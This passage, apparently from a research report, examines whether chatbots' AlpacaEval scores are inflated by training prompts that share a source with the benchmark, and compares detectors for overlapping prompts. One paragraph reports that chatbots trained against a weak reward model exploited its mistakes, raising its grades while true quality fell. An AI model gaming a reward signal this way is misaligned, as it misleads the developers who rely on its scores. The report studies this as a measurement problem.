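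"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" reports this test for four sizes of Guanaco and three rival models, but not for the models trained on the other seven datasets, which would have been the most useful comparison. GPT-4 chose the better of two answers, and the results are given as Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

| Chatbot | Vicuna-bench | OpenAssistant test |
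|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 33B | 992 | 1002 |
| Vicuna-13B | 974 | 936 |
| ChatGPT | 966 | 1015 |
| Guanaco 13B | 913 | 885 |
| Guanaco 7B | 879 | 860 |

If a shared source helped Guanaco, it should compare better with its rivals on the OpenAssistant test than on Vicuna-bench. The four Guanaco models do gain 10 to 48 Elo points relative to Vicuna-13B and 26 to 64 relative to GPT-4, but they lose 39 to 77 relative to ChatGPT. Guanaco 65B goes from 56 points ahead of ChatGPT to 7 points behind, which is roughly a drop from winning 58% of comparisons to winning 49%.

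Language may explain some of this. Dettmers and colleagues note that Vicuna trained only on English, while OpenAssistant's data and the test are multilingual, so Guanaco's gain over Vicuna may have nothing to do with the kind of request the volunteers wrote. ChatGPT's strength in other languages could also hide an advantage for Guanaco. The ratings also depend on the judge. On Vicuna-bench, human raters placed Guanaco 7B third of eight chatbots, while GPT-4 placed it last. Even so, a large and general advantage from the shared source should have shown against all three rivals, and it did not.

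### Changing only the prompts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes every answer, so researchers can change the prompts without changing which model writes the answers. Ivison and colleagues did this with TÜLU 2 13B, the chatbot they had used to compare preference datasets. They trained it with PPO, using reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters.

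Their clearest test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with separate training and test parts. Training on one part and testing on the other is a textbook case of same-source overlap. Each problem has a correct answer, so the score does not depend on an LLM judge. They compared three sets of prompts: problems from GSM8K's training part, mathematical prompts from other datasets, and general requests from UltraFeedback.

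Training on GSM8K's own problems with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on the test set from 46% to 62%. Training on the full set of 60,908 general UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model of the same size raised it to 58%, so most of the gain did not require matching prompts. The advantage of prompts from the same source was about four points, although the comparison is rough because the prompt sets differ in size.

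Ivison and colleagues found that mathematical prompts from other datasets were less useful than GSM8K's own, and that several reward models had difficulty using them. This suggests that taking prompts from the same source as the test can help in ways that matching its topic does not. Each GSM8K problem is a short story followed by a question with a numerical answer, and other mathematical prompts may not prepare a model for that form as well.

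The results also depended on the quality of the reward model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the chatbot did worse when trained on mathematical prompts than when trained on UltraFeedback's prompts. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this reward model generalized poorly to prompts unlike those in its own training data. If so, matching the chatbot's training prompts to the test can lower performance when the reward model has not learned to judge such prompts. A self-aligned model that grades its own answers could have the same problem.

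Matching prompts did not improve overall performance. Ivison and colleagues mixed 20,000 mathematical and 20,000 coding prompts with UltraFeedback's and drew a training set of the usual size from the combination. With each of four reward models, the average score over 11 tests fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points. GSM8K accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. When they started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model instead, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, mostly because the reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6.

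One of the preference datasets they compare, HH-RLHF, shares a source with AlpacaEval. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts in HH-RLHF and 129 of AlpacaEval's questions. Training on 158,530 HH-RLHF preferences raised the instruction-following average by only 1.2 points, whereas training on 60,908 UltraFeedback preferences raised it by 8.6. The datasets differ in their answers and preferences as well as their prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a shared source, but it does show that other properties of the data can easily outweigh that effect.

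### Real and synthetic chat prompts

In the experiment most relevant to this report's AlpacaEval scores, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia compared two sources of chat prompts (*Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, 2025). (This is a different team from the Sun and colleagues who built Dromedary.) The Nvidia team started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that it had fine-tuned on 100,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with answers from a much larger Nvidia model.

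The fine-tuned chatbot then wrote several answers to each prompt in a new set, and a reward model graded them. The chatbot was trained to prefer its highest-graded answer to a randomly chosen one. One version used more prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which real visitors had typed, and the other used synthetic prompts. Both versions used the same models to write and grade the answers.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 1,024 other LMSYS prompts and on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They judged the answers with the same reward model and measured the win rate against the model's answers from before this stage of training. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over three training runs.

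| Training prompts | Win rate on LMSYS prompts (%) | Win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 |
| Synthetic | 67.3 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 1.1 |

The LMSYS version was 3.2 points better on LMSYS prompts and 1.7 points worse on AlpacaEval. This reversal suggests that part of its advantage on LMSYS prompts came from the shared source, since it should have led on both tests if LMSYS prompts were just better training material. Adding the two differences gives a source effect of 4.9 points, with a confidence interval of about ±2.8 points if the errors in the four figures are independent.

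Repeated prompts are unlikely to explain the LMSYS version's 3.2-point lead. If 9% of the LMSYS test prompts had near-identical matches in training, that version would need to win about 35 percentage points more often on those prompts to produce the lead. A gain that large is hard to believe for a model trained on its own answers.

If OpenAssistant prompts had an effect of the same size on AlpacaEval's 188 OpenAssistant questions, the overall AlpacaEval score would rise by about 1.1 points. This is only a rough estimate. Both versions had already trained on 100,000 LMSYS prompts, which may have reduced the difference between them. On the other hand, the synthetic prompts may resemble some of AlpacaEval's questions, such as the 80 from GPT-4, in which case the 4.9 points include an advantage for the synthetic version too.

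In the same study, nearly all the gains that models made on LMSYS prompts also appeared on AlpacaEval, whose requests come from different people. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained models on LMSYS prompts with nine combinations of training method and settings, using the same large reward model each time. The 8-billion-parameter models had an average win rate of 69.7% on LMSYS prompts and 70.1% on AlpacaEval. The 70-billion-parameter models averaged 77.6% on both.

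The source of the training prompts may have had an effect even if the gains were equal, since one test may be easier to improve on than the other. The version trained on synthetic prompts gained six points more on AlpacaEval than on LMSYS prompts, which suggests that AlpacaEval is easier. Training on LMSYS prompts may have made up for that difference. Still, a source effect of around five points is small compared with the models' total gains, which were at least 20 points above the 50% they would have scored without any improvement.

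The study also bears on the worry that a chatbot might exploit a reward model that works best on one kind of request. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a weaker reward model on preferences over LMSYS prompts and then trained chatbots against it. Its grades kept rising while the original reward model's grades fell, so the chatbots were exploiting its mistakes. If the weaker model had remained more reliable on LMSYS prompts, the chatbots should have done better there than on AlpacaEval. But the 8-billion-parameter chatbot, trained with the method that worked best elsewhere, did about equally badly on both, scoring 57.3% on LMSYS prompts and 58.5% on AlpacaEval.

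Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tracked the models' MT-bench scores during training, but learned almost nothing from them because the scores fluctuated so much. A model may therefore improve on AlpacaEval and not on MT-bench simply because MT-bench's 80 two-turn questions are too few to show a real improvement.

### Practicing the task and seeing the test

When a training pool contains both test questions and similar questions, a model's gain could come from either. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, separated the two effects using GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. They divided each of several datasets into three equal parts: one for fine-tuning, one for testing, and a third with other examples of the same task.

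Some models had an extra round of pretraining on the test part, with its answers, while others had one on the third part, which contained similar examples. Both groups then went through ordinary fine-tuning. On three summarization datasets, the two groups did about equally well, and both usually did better than models without the extra round. Most of the benefit of seeing the test therefore came from additional practice at the task.

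The order of training mattered. Models that Palavalli and colleagues fine-tuned directly on the test part did better than all the others. Memorized answers are evidently most useful when the model learns them last, because no later training can overwrite them. Chatbot developers usually use their prompt pools in the final stages of training, so a test question with a good answer in such a pool could raise scores more than the summarization results suggest.

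Self-aligned chatbots often train on prompts that have no existing answers. Palavalli and colleagues do not count this as contamination, which they define as a leak that reveals something about the correct answer. They call training on the test's inputs alone "transductive learning", and expect it to improve scores too. By their definition, most of the prompts in Dromedary-2's pool could not contaminate AlpacaEval, even if some were identical to its questions. Such overlap would still matter to a reader who wants to know whether the score will hold up on new requests.

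These results may not apply directly to current models. GPT-2 Large started out poor at summarization, so training on the task could improve it a lot. Larger models also generally memorize more from fewer repetitions. Finally, summarization scores measure similarity to a reference text, which rewards memorized wording more directly than an LLM judge does.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a shared prompt source on a self-aligned model. The Nvidia study comes closest, because the chatbot wrote its own answers during the stage in which prompts were compared. But it had first been trained on a much larger model's answers, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers it wrote. Neither of the two prompt sources was among AlpacaEval's five sources.

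A direct test would train two copies of the same base model with the same self-alignment recipe, one using OpenAssistant prompts and the other using an equal number of prompts from a pool such as Dolly. Researchers would then compare the two chatbots separately on AlpacaEval's 188 OpenAssistant questions and its other 617 questions. If the prompt source matters, the OpenAssistant version should have a larger advantage on the 188 than on the other 617.

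Using AlpacaEval alone, researchers could detect only a large effect in this way. If win rates are near 50% and outcomes are independent, the difference between the two advantages has a standard error of about six points. A source effect of five points, as in the Nvidia study, would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers would need more OpenAssistant questions, for example from the 953 that Dettmers and colleagues collected.

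Testing recipes such as Self-Rewarding would require a third version of the chatbot, trained on prompts a model generated from OpenAssistant examples. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers can use a small sample of Arena data to generate synthetic data close to the original. If training on generated prompts gives the same advantage as training on the originals, a developer could benefit from a shared source while using only a few thousand of its prompts.

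## Finding and removing overlapping prompts

AlpacaEval's questions and most of the training pools are public, so anyone can search the pools for the questions. The main methods are exact matching, n-gram overlap, embedding similarity, and retrieval followed by a language model's judgment. In Alpaca, the training set that grew out of the Self-Instruct seeds, the share of AlpacaEval questions with a match ranges from zero to 47%, depending on which method defines a match.

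### Matching the words

Exact matching puts two prompts into a standard form, usually lower case without punctuation or extra spaces, and checks whether they are identical. It almost never flags prompts that don't overlap, but it misses a match if a single word has changed. It can also miss a test question inside a longer training prompt, unless the program searches for the question within each prompt. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which describes a cybersecurity chatbot from Cisco, shows a training prompt that contains the benchmark question "When are hops added to the brewing process?" and its answer as a worked example, followed by an unrelated question about reciting pi.

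N-gram overlap looks for shared runs of words, so it can find partial copies. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, the report on an openly documented family of chatbots, use runs of eight. A word in the test prompt counts as matched if it belongs to an 8-gram that also occurs in the training prompt. For a test prompt $x$ with $m$ words and a training prompt $z$, the overlap is

$$o(x,z) = \frac{\text{number of words of } x \text{ that lie in an 8-gram also found in } z}{m}$$

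They flag the test prompt if $o(x,z)$ exceeds 0.5 for any single training prompt. If a forty-word question shares only its ten-word opening with a training prompt, the overlap is 25% and the question is not flagged. This example counts words for simplicity, but they count tokens, which can include punctuation marks and parts of words.

The rule works badly on short prompts, and AlpacaEval has many of those. "How do you get water in the desert?" has eight words and so only one 8-gram, which means a training prompt must contain the whole question to match. Another AlpacaEval prompt, "what is needed for self-sufficient living spaces", has seven words and no 8-gram, so the rule misses even an exact copy. If the program splits "self-sufficient" at the hyphen, the prompt has eight words and a copy can be detected, so two searches with the same run length and threshold can give different results.

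Longer prompts can also escape if the changes are spread evenly enough to break up every run of eight. In a Google study of private training data, *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) removed prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M that shared a 10-gram with an earlier one. When they read the remaining prompts, they found more than 16,000 that followed two templates, both requests for text of a given length about the chemical industry. The fixed parts of the templates are only a few words long, and the parts between them vary, so no 10-gram linked the prompts.

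N-gram overlap can also match different questions. Weerawardhena and colleagues show a benchmark question about whether a particular crane could lift Mount Everest, matched to a training prompt with the same question about Mount Emei. The first eight of the benchmark question's nine words are identical in both. This match is probably useful for a chat test, since the same answer works for both questions. Lambert and colleagues also value the method for finding mathematics problems that differ only in their numbers.

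### Matching the meaning

An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and places prompts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two prompts' vectors point in the same direction, and the developer chooses a cut-off above which the prompts count as a match. Weerawardhena and colleagues give their lower limit as 0.75 in some places and 0.8 in others. They also set an upper limit of 0.95, reasoning that exact matching finds anything closer. But a short question with one changed word could score above 0.95 without being an exact match or sharing an 8-gram, and then all three methods would miss it.

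Prompts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when the requests differ. Weerawardhena and colleagues, for example, show a match between "How do you prevent SQL injection?" and a request for a short article on checking user input, which must end with a prescribed sentence in capital letters. A good answer to one would be a poor answer to the other. Lambert and colleagues tried embeddings but went back to n-grams because they found it hard to tell a real paraphrase from a prompt of the same general kind.

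A language model can make that distinction more directly. LMSYS's *Catch me if you can!*, a 2023 announcement of a tool called the LLM decontaminator, describes a two-step search. For each test question, an embedding search retrieves the $k$ most similar training prompts. A strong model such as GPT-4 then checks whether one member of each pair is a rewording of the other. The first step greatly reduces the number of checks. With $k = 5$, AlpacaEval would need 4,025, while comparing every question with each of Dromedary-2's 150,000 fine-tuning prompts would need about 121 million.

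LMSYS developed the tool after simpler n-gram and embedding searches failed to detect reworded test questions in an experiment. The team paraphrased or translated questions from well-known tests and trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on the reworded versions. The model scored 85.9 on MMLU, about as well as GPT-4. Embeddings could not distinguish a reworded American history question from other questions in the same subject.

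The experiment shows that a model can benefit from training on reworded test questions that standard searches miss. Reworded prompts may raise an AlpacaEval score much less, because AlpacaEval has no answer key. Each MMLU question has one correct option, which a model can memorize under any wording.

LMSYS compared the detectors on 200 pairs of MMLU questions, half reworded and half random. The LLM decontaminator had the best F1 score, which combines the share of rewordings found with the share of alarms that were correct, and it was the only method with no false alarms. But random pairs are easy to reject. A real training pool contains many prompts on the same subject as a test question, and those are harder to judge. The LLM also checks only the pairs that the embedding search retrieves, and one embedding model in the trial failed on translated questions.

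The table below applies the four methods to invented training prompts that resemble the question about water in the desert. The entries for exact matching and 8-grams follow from the rules above. The other two columns show expected results, since the actual results depend on the models and the cut-off.

| Training prompt | Exact match | 8-gram overlap | Embedding similarity | Retrieval and LLM verdict |
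|---|---|---|---|---|
| "how do you get water in the desert" | match | match | match, unless above an upper limit | match |
| "How do you get water in a desert?" | no match | no match | probably a match | probably a match |
| "I'm lost in the Sahara. Where can I find something to drink?" | no match | no match | probably a match | probably a match |
| "How do you get water in the desert temple in Minecraft?" | no match | match | probably a match | probably no match |
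| "How do you find shade in the desert?" | no match | no match | probably a match | probably no match |

The 8-gram rule misses a copy in which "a" replaces "the", yet it flags a question about a video game.

### AlpacaEval questions in the public pools

Lambert and colleagues searched many public datasets before choosing their training data, and AlpacaEval was one of the tests they searched for. They compared only the user's side of each conversation, because developers often replace the answers. They considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. For AlpacaEval, that means 17 questions. Three of the chat collections that appear throughout the debate about AlpacaEval were far above the limit:

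| Collection | Share of AlpacaEval with a match | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 46.5% | 374 |
| ShareGPT | 19.2% | 155 |
| OpenAssistant 2, English only | 18.3% | 147 |

Because the 8-gram rule requires long stretches of identical wording, most of these matches are probably copies or near copies. AlpacaEval and the popular training pools therefore overlap at the level of individual prompts, at least for developers who used the pools in full.

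The OpenAssistant figure is the easiest to explain because AlpacaEval took 188 questions from that project. If all 147 matches are among those questions, the search found 78% of them, and some of the rest may be too short for the rule to match. In that case, a developer who trained on every English prompt in the second OpenAssistant release trained on most of the 188 questions.

The first release seems safer if the developer uses only part of it. Lambert and colleagues left out OpenAssistant 2 but still trained on 7,132 OpenAssistant prompts, selected from 88,838 messages, which is exactly the number of rows in the first release's training and validation files combined. Weerawardhena and colleagues later searched the finished Tülu 3 training mix with the same 8-gram rule and found matches for 2.61% of AlpacaEval, or 21 questions, so the OpenAssistant prompts can account for at most 21 matches.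 Lambert and colleagues do not mark OpenAssistant as a dataset from which they deleted contaminated prompts. A selection of that size from both files would probably have included many more of AlpacaEval's 188 OpenAssistant questions. The low count therefore supports the earlier inference that those questions come from the validation file and that the training file contains few of them.

ShareGPT's 155 matches are more surprising, because AlpacaEval does not list ShareGPT as a source. The number is close to the 156 Koala queries in AlpacaEval, but Lambert and colleagues do not divide the matches by source, and the Koala team had removed queries that matched its own copy of ShareGPT. Some matches could instead be Vicuna questions that users later asked ChatGPT. Whatever the explanation, ShareGPT and AlpacaEval share actual questions as well as similar users.

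Dromedary-2's training pool therefore probably contained AlpacaEval questions. Sun and colleagues used an unfiltered reproduction of ShareGPT, and Lambert and colleagues searched one that they say most later work used. If both used the same copy, the pool contained up to about 155 AlpacaEval questions, though probably fewer, because Sun and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation. Even if Dromedary-2 won on all 155 because it had seen them, its 88.32% win rate would be at most 2.8 points too high, by the calculation used earlier for shared sources. The real effect is probably much smaller, since the model wrote its own training answers.

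The overlap matters more for Vicuna because it was trained on ChatGPT's replies as well as the prompts. If its unreleased training set resembled the copy that Lambert and colleagues searched, Vicuna also had an advantage, which could obscure a moderate benefit from OpenAssistant in the earlier comparison between Vicuna and the models trained on OpenAssistant.

ShareGPT prompts also reach models through other datasets. Lambert and colleagues found some in UltraFeedback and removed them because the people who shared those chats had never agreed to their use in training. The Temporal Self-Rewarding models were trained on UltraFeedback examples, so their training data may include ShareGPT prompts that their developers do not mention.

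### Conflicting counts for LMSYS-Chat-1M

Visitors contributed the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M between April and August 2023, when AlpacaEval's source questions were already public. People trying out chatbots may well have pasted in known test questions. This affects the Nvidia experiment, which used AlpacaEval as a test from outside LMSYS-Chat-1M. If each of the 374 matching questions occurred once in the million conversations, a random 100,000 would include about 37 of them, and more if some were repeated. But the version trained on more LMSYS prompts still scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval, so any copies cannot have helped it much.

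Yu and colleagues arrived at a very different count. They removed every LMSYS-Chat-1M prompt that shared a 10-gram with an AlpacaEval question, and report that this eliminated fewer than twenty. They had already reduced the collection to about 232,000 prompts by keeping only the opening messages of English conversations, dropping conversations with inappropriate content or redacted names, and removing duplicates.

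These steps explain part of the difference. AlpacaEval questions of eight or nine words can match under an 8-gram rule but not under a 10-gram rule, and some copies may have been in later messages or in the conversations that Yu and colleagues dropped. But they removed a prompt if it shared even one run with a question, whether or not the run covered half the question. These differences seem unlikely to account for the whole gap between 374 matching questions and fewer than twenty matching prompts.

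The count is also doubtful. Yu and colleagues report that this step cut the collection by about 12,000 prompts, from about 232,000 to about 220,000. One appendix says they searched with 10-gram matching, and another says 8-gram. Their count is therefore weak evidence that LMSYS-Chat-1M is nearly free of AlpacaEval questions, and the higher count from Lambert and colleagues is the better guide.

### Four detectors on the same pools

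Weerawardhena and colleagues applied all four methods to several public training sets. The figures below are percentages of AlpacaEval questions for which a method found at least one match.

| Training set | Number of examples | Exact match | 8-gram overlap | Embedding similarity | Embedding match confirmed by an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 46.58 | 13.6 |
| WizardLM | 70,000 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 36.07 | 5.3 |
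| Tülu 2 mix | 326,154 | 4.60 | 22.73 | 50.08 | 27.0 |
| Tülu 3 mix | 939,343 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 40.67 | 8.9 |
| OpenOrca | 4,233,923 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 41.74 | 6.8 |

For Alpaca, the percentages correspond to 2 questions found by exact matching, none by 8-grams, 375 by embeddings and about 110 after the LLM check. The two exact matches are presumably too short to contain an 8-gram.

Overlap percentages can mislead when they are given without the method used to measure them. AlpacaEval overlaps by 46.5% with LMSYS-Chat-1M and by 46.58% with Alpaca. The LMSYS figure comes from an 8-gram search and mostly reflects copied text, while the Alpaca figure comes from embedding matches, most of which the LLM rejected.

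Embeddings show high overlap even where a common source is unlikely. OpenOrca consists of academic tasks, yet 41.74% of AlpacaEval has a close neighbour in it. OpenOrca has more than four million examples, so it contains something similar to many questions by chance. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, embeddings matched 90.60% of the problems to something in OpenOrca, but the LLM confirmed only 0.8%.

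Alpaca is the smallest set in the table, yet only the Tülu 2 mix has more LLM-confirmed matches. This may be because Alpaca shares an origin with AlpacaEval's Self-Instruct questions. A model that writes 52,000 variations on one group's seeds may well reproduce some of that group's test tasks in other words. Weerawardhena and colleagues do not break the matches down by source, so this is a conjecture. LMSYS found a reworded programming-test problem in CodeAlpaca, another training set that a GPT model generated. Developers who generate their own prompts, as the Dromedary and Self-Rewarding teams did, therefore have reason to search them too, and an 8-gram search would be a poor way to find reworded tasks.

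Under the 8-gram rule, the number of matching questions fell from 183 in the Tülu 2 mix to 21 in the Tülu 3 mix, which shows that choosing different data can remove most copies. Between the two versions, the Tülu team replaced ShareGPT with WildChat, a collection of conversations that users had agreed to share, and screened its new datasets.

Known cases of copying give some idea of how reliable the methods are. Open-Platypus, a training set for reasoning, openly includes problems from the MATH test. Exact matching found 97.80% of the MATH problems in it, embeddings found 99.78%, and the LLM confirmed 91.0%. The 8-gram search found only 42.78%. That should be impossible if most of the problems have at least eight words, since any exact copy of that length also satisfies the 8-gram rule. The program may have split formulas or long texts in a way that broke up the matches. Whatever the cause,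 a low n-gram figure does not prove that a pool is clean.

The LLM figures also need caution. Weerawardhena and colleagues write that they checked a subset of the embedding matches, so the LLM may not have seen every pair counted for a given pool. Their upper limit of 0.95 also excluded the closest pairs. Both choices would make the LLM count too low, but it would be too high if the LLM accepted loose paraphrases.

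### Deleting what the search finds

Developers can delete the matching training prompts or drop the whole dataset. Lambert and colleagues dropped any dataset that overlapped with a test they had reserved for the final evaluation. If a dataset overlapped with a test they used during development, such as AlpacaEval, they dropped the dataset only if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise deleted the matching examples.

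Deleting overlapping examples usually does little harm. The coding dataset Evol CodeAlpaca overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval's programming problems, but Lambert and colleagues had to delete only 3.5% of the dataset to remove the overlap. They report small drops in performance after several rounds of cleaning. The earlier scores could have been inflated, or the model could have lost some useful training examples, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

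The best detector depends on the purpose. A developer cleaning a pool of 150,000 prompts can tolerate false alarms, because each removes only one training prompt, whereas a missed copy stays in the data. Someone estimating how much of a test has leaked needs a method with few false alarms. Requiring the two prompts to also share something specific, such as a person's name or a pasted document, would stop n-gram matching from flagging prompts that share only a stock phrase, but it would not help find reworded prompts.

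### Why the shared source survives

Deleting copies leaves behind the other prompts that the same people wrote. An experiment by Yu and colleagues comes close to removing every individual prompt while keeping the source. They wanted to train chatbots on the kinds of requests real users make without exposing anyone's actual messages.

They first trained a model to write prompts like those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, using differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single training example can affect the result. To test the protection, they planted fake phone numbers and addresses in the training data. A generator trained without differential privacy reproduced some that appeared 10 times and all that appeared 100 times, but the private one reproduced none. They then selected 180,000 of the private generator's prompts to match the mix of topics in the real collection.

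Next, they fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on prompts from different sources, all answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 800 held-out prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the model trained on real LMSYS prompts won 68.9% of comparisons with a model trained on academic FLAN prompts, and the model trained on the private imitations won 67.8%. Replacing every real prompt with an imitation therefore lowered the win rate by only 1.1 percentage points.

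At least part of that advantage evidently comes from training on chat prompts rather than academic tasks, whoever wrote the prompts. On AlpacaEval, where the opponent was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the model trained on real LMSYS prompts scored 74.2%, the one trained on imitations 71.6%, and the FLAN model 63.9%. Deleting individual prompts would hardly reduce whatever part of the advantage does come from the source.

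Tülu 3 contains an even clearer example of similarity that a search for copies misses. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write 29,980 new training prompts based on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Weerawardhena and colleagues found no exact or 8-gram matches between the Tülu 3 mix and IFEval. But when Lambert and colleagues left out these prompts and their synthetic mathematics and coding prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. No other score fell by more than 2.4 points. Practice on IFEval's types of constraint therefore accounted for up to 19 points of the model's score.

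Recent recipes often train on the same types of task that the tests measure. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models without human preferences or reference answers on about 13,000 prompts, of which 5,000 gave explicit instructions to follow, 5,000 were writing prompts and 3,000 were synthetic requests for help with decisions. Their tests included two of instruction following and two of writing. Searching for copied prompts could not show how much this similarity in task type improved the scores. The similarity does not explain all of the gains, because one of their models, GLM-4.7-Flash, improved most on Arena-Hard, a general chat test, where its score rose from 28.3 to 47.8.

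Loosening the threshold would catch more rewordings, but it would also delete unrelated prompts. With runs of five words instead of eight, the rule would catch "How do you get water in a desert?", but it would also catch "How do you get water stains out of silk?", because the first five words are the same as in the test question and make up more than half of it. A low cut-off for embeddings would delete Alpaca prompts close to 375 AlpacaEval questions, although the LLM confirmed a rewording for only about 110. Many of the deleted prompts would be ordinary requests that any assistant needs to handle, such as advice on exercise or help with code.

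Even then, prompts from the same source would remain. Prompts such as the Linux poem and the pirate's lesson in recursion have too little in common for any reasonable threshold to link them. To remove that kind of overlap, a developer has to leave out the whole collection, as Lambert and colleagues did with ShareGPT. The replacement may still come from similar people. WildChat also contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and its overlap with AlpacaEval was below the 5% cutoff for their list of serious cases. When they trained without WildChat, the model's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate fell from 12.4% to 7.5%. Some of that loss may reflect the GPT-4 answers that came with the WildChat prompts, but an 8-gram search would have found little connection between WildChat and AlpacaEval.

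## Tests and disclosures that address a shared source

A developer who can't remove a shared source from the training data can still change how the test is scored, or at least tell readers about the connection. Some of these remedies take almost no work, while others require retraining every model in the comparison.

### Scoring each source separately

AlpacaEval labels every question with its source, so a developer can report a separate win rate for each of the five sources, or leave out the sources that the model trained on. Neither requires new verdicts from the judge. Suppose a model trained on OpenAssistant prompts wins on 80% of all 805 questions and 90% of the 188 from OpenAssistant. Without those 188, its win rate is 77%.

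A score based on fewer questions is less precise. A win rate $w$ on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. The table gives this error for a model that wins 80% of the time.

| Questions scored | Number | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All of AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.4 |
| OpenAssistant only | 188 | 2.9 |
| All except OpenAssistant | 617 | 1.6 |
| All except OpenAssistant and Anthropic | 488 | 1.8 |
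| Self-Instruct and Vicuna only | 332 | 2.2 |

Leaving out a source therefore costs little precision. Measuring how much the source helped is much harder. A high win rate on the OpenAssistant questions may only mean that they are easy, so the developer needs a second model, trained on other prompts, for comparison. If $A$ trained on OpenAssistant and $B$ did not, the estimated effect is

$$(w_A^{OA} - w_A^{rest}) - (w_B^{OA} - w_B^{rest})$$

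If all four win rates are near 80% and outcomes are independent, this estimate has a standard error of about 4.7 points. The true effect would have to be about 13 points to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level, well above the 4.9 points in the Nvidia experiment. Even with Dettmers and colleagues' 953 OpenAssistant prompts, it would have to be about 8 points, because the other 617 questions have sampling error too. These figures are somewhat too high, because two models tend to win and lose on the same questions, which cancels part of the error.

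Leaving out shared sources removes more questions when the models being compared trained on different ones, because a developer has to drop every source that either model used. To compare Dromedary with Dromedary-2, a developer would have to drop the Self-Instruct, OpenAssistant and Anthropic questions, and only 236 would remain. AlpacaEval's source labels show only where its makers found each question. Lambert and colleagues matched about 155 of the questions to ShareGPT, but AlpacaEval has no ShareGPT label, so a developer who trained on ShareGPT would have to find those questions before leaving them out.

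### In-domain and out-of-domain results

Some developers report separate scores for held-out prompts from their training source (in-domain) and prompts from elsewhere (out-of-domain). A gain that appears only in the in-domain score probably depends on the source. The method requires developers to judge correctly which prompts come from elsewhere.

*daDPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that trains a small chatbot to imitate a larger one, using 49,839 opening prompts from ShareGPT. For each prompt, the larger model wrote the preferred answer and the smaller model wrote the rejected one. The method trains the smaller model on these pairs and also pulls its word probabilities towards the larger model's. The paper calls its test on 300 other ShareGPT prompts in-domain, and its tests on MT-bench and AlpacaEval out-of-domain.

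The label is reasonable for MT-bench, whose questions do not come from ShareGPT. LMSYS built both MT-bench and the teacher in the experiment below, a version of Vicuna, so the two are loosely connected.

The label is too strong for AlpacaEval, which overlaps with ShareGPT. Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept only opening prompts and removed duplicates, so their training set probably did not contain all 155 matching questions. But the teacher had trained on ShareGPT conversations, including the replies, and could have passed on what it learned from them. Most of AlpacaEval has no known link to ShareGPT, so "partly related" would be a better description.

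The results below are for a Vicuna model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers removed 20% of the parameters to make the student. The ShareGPT column gives the student's wins minus its losses against the teacher, as a percentage of all comparisons.

| Model | MT-bench | AlpacaEval (%) | ShareGPT, against the teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.74 | 65.7 | 0.0 |
| Student before training | 3.06 | 26.8 | −50.6 |
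| Student, earlier method | 3.78 | 50.9 | −31.0 |
| Student, daDPO | 3.84 | 54.0 | −7.3 |

The new method improves on the earlier one by 23.7 points in-domain, on ShareGPT, and by 3.1 points on AlpacaEval. These gains differ partly because the scores use different scales. Turning a loss into a win moves the ShareGPT score by two steps, so the 23.7-point gain corresponds to about 12 points of ordinary win rate, counting a tie as half a win. The 3.1-point gain on AlpacaEval is within about 1.25 standard errors of zero.

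Even so, the difference between a gain of 12 points and a gain of 3 may not show a strong effect of the source, because the two tests use different opponents. On ShareGPT the opponent is the teacher, whose probabilities the student has learned to match, so the student's answers may tie with the teacher's more often because they resemble them. On AlpacaEval the opponent is OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The Nvidia team avoided this problem by using the same opponent and the same judge for both sets of prompts, which requires only some extra judging.

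### Giving every model the same training

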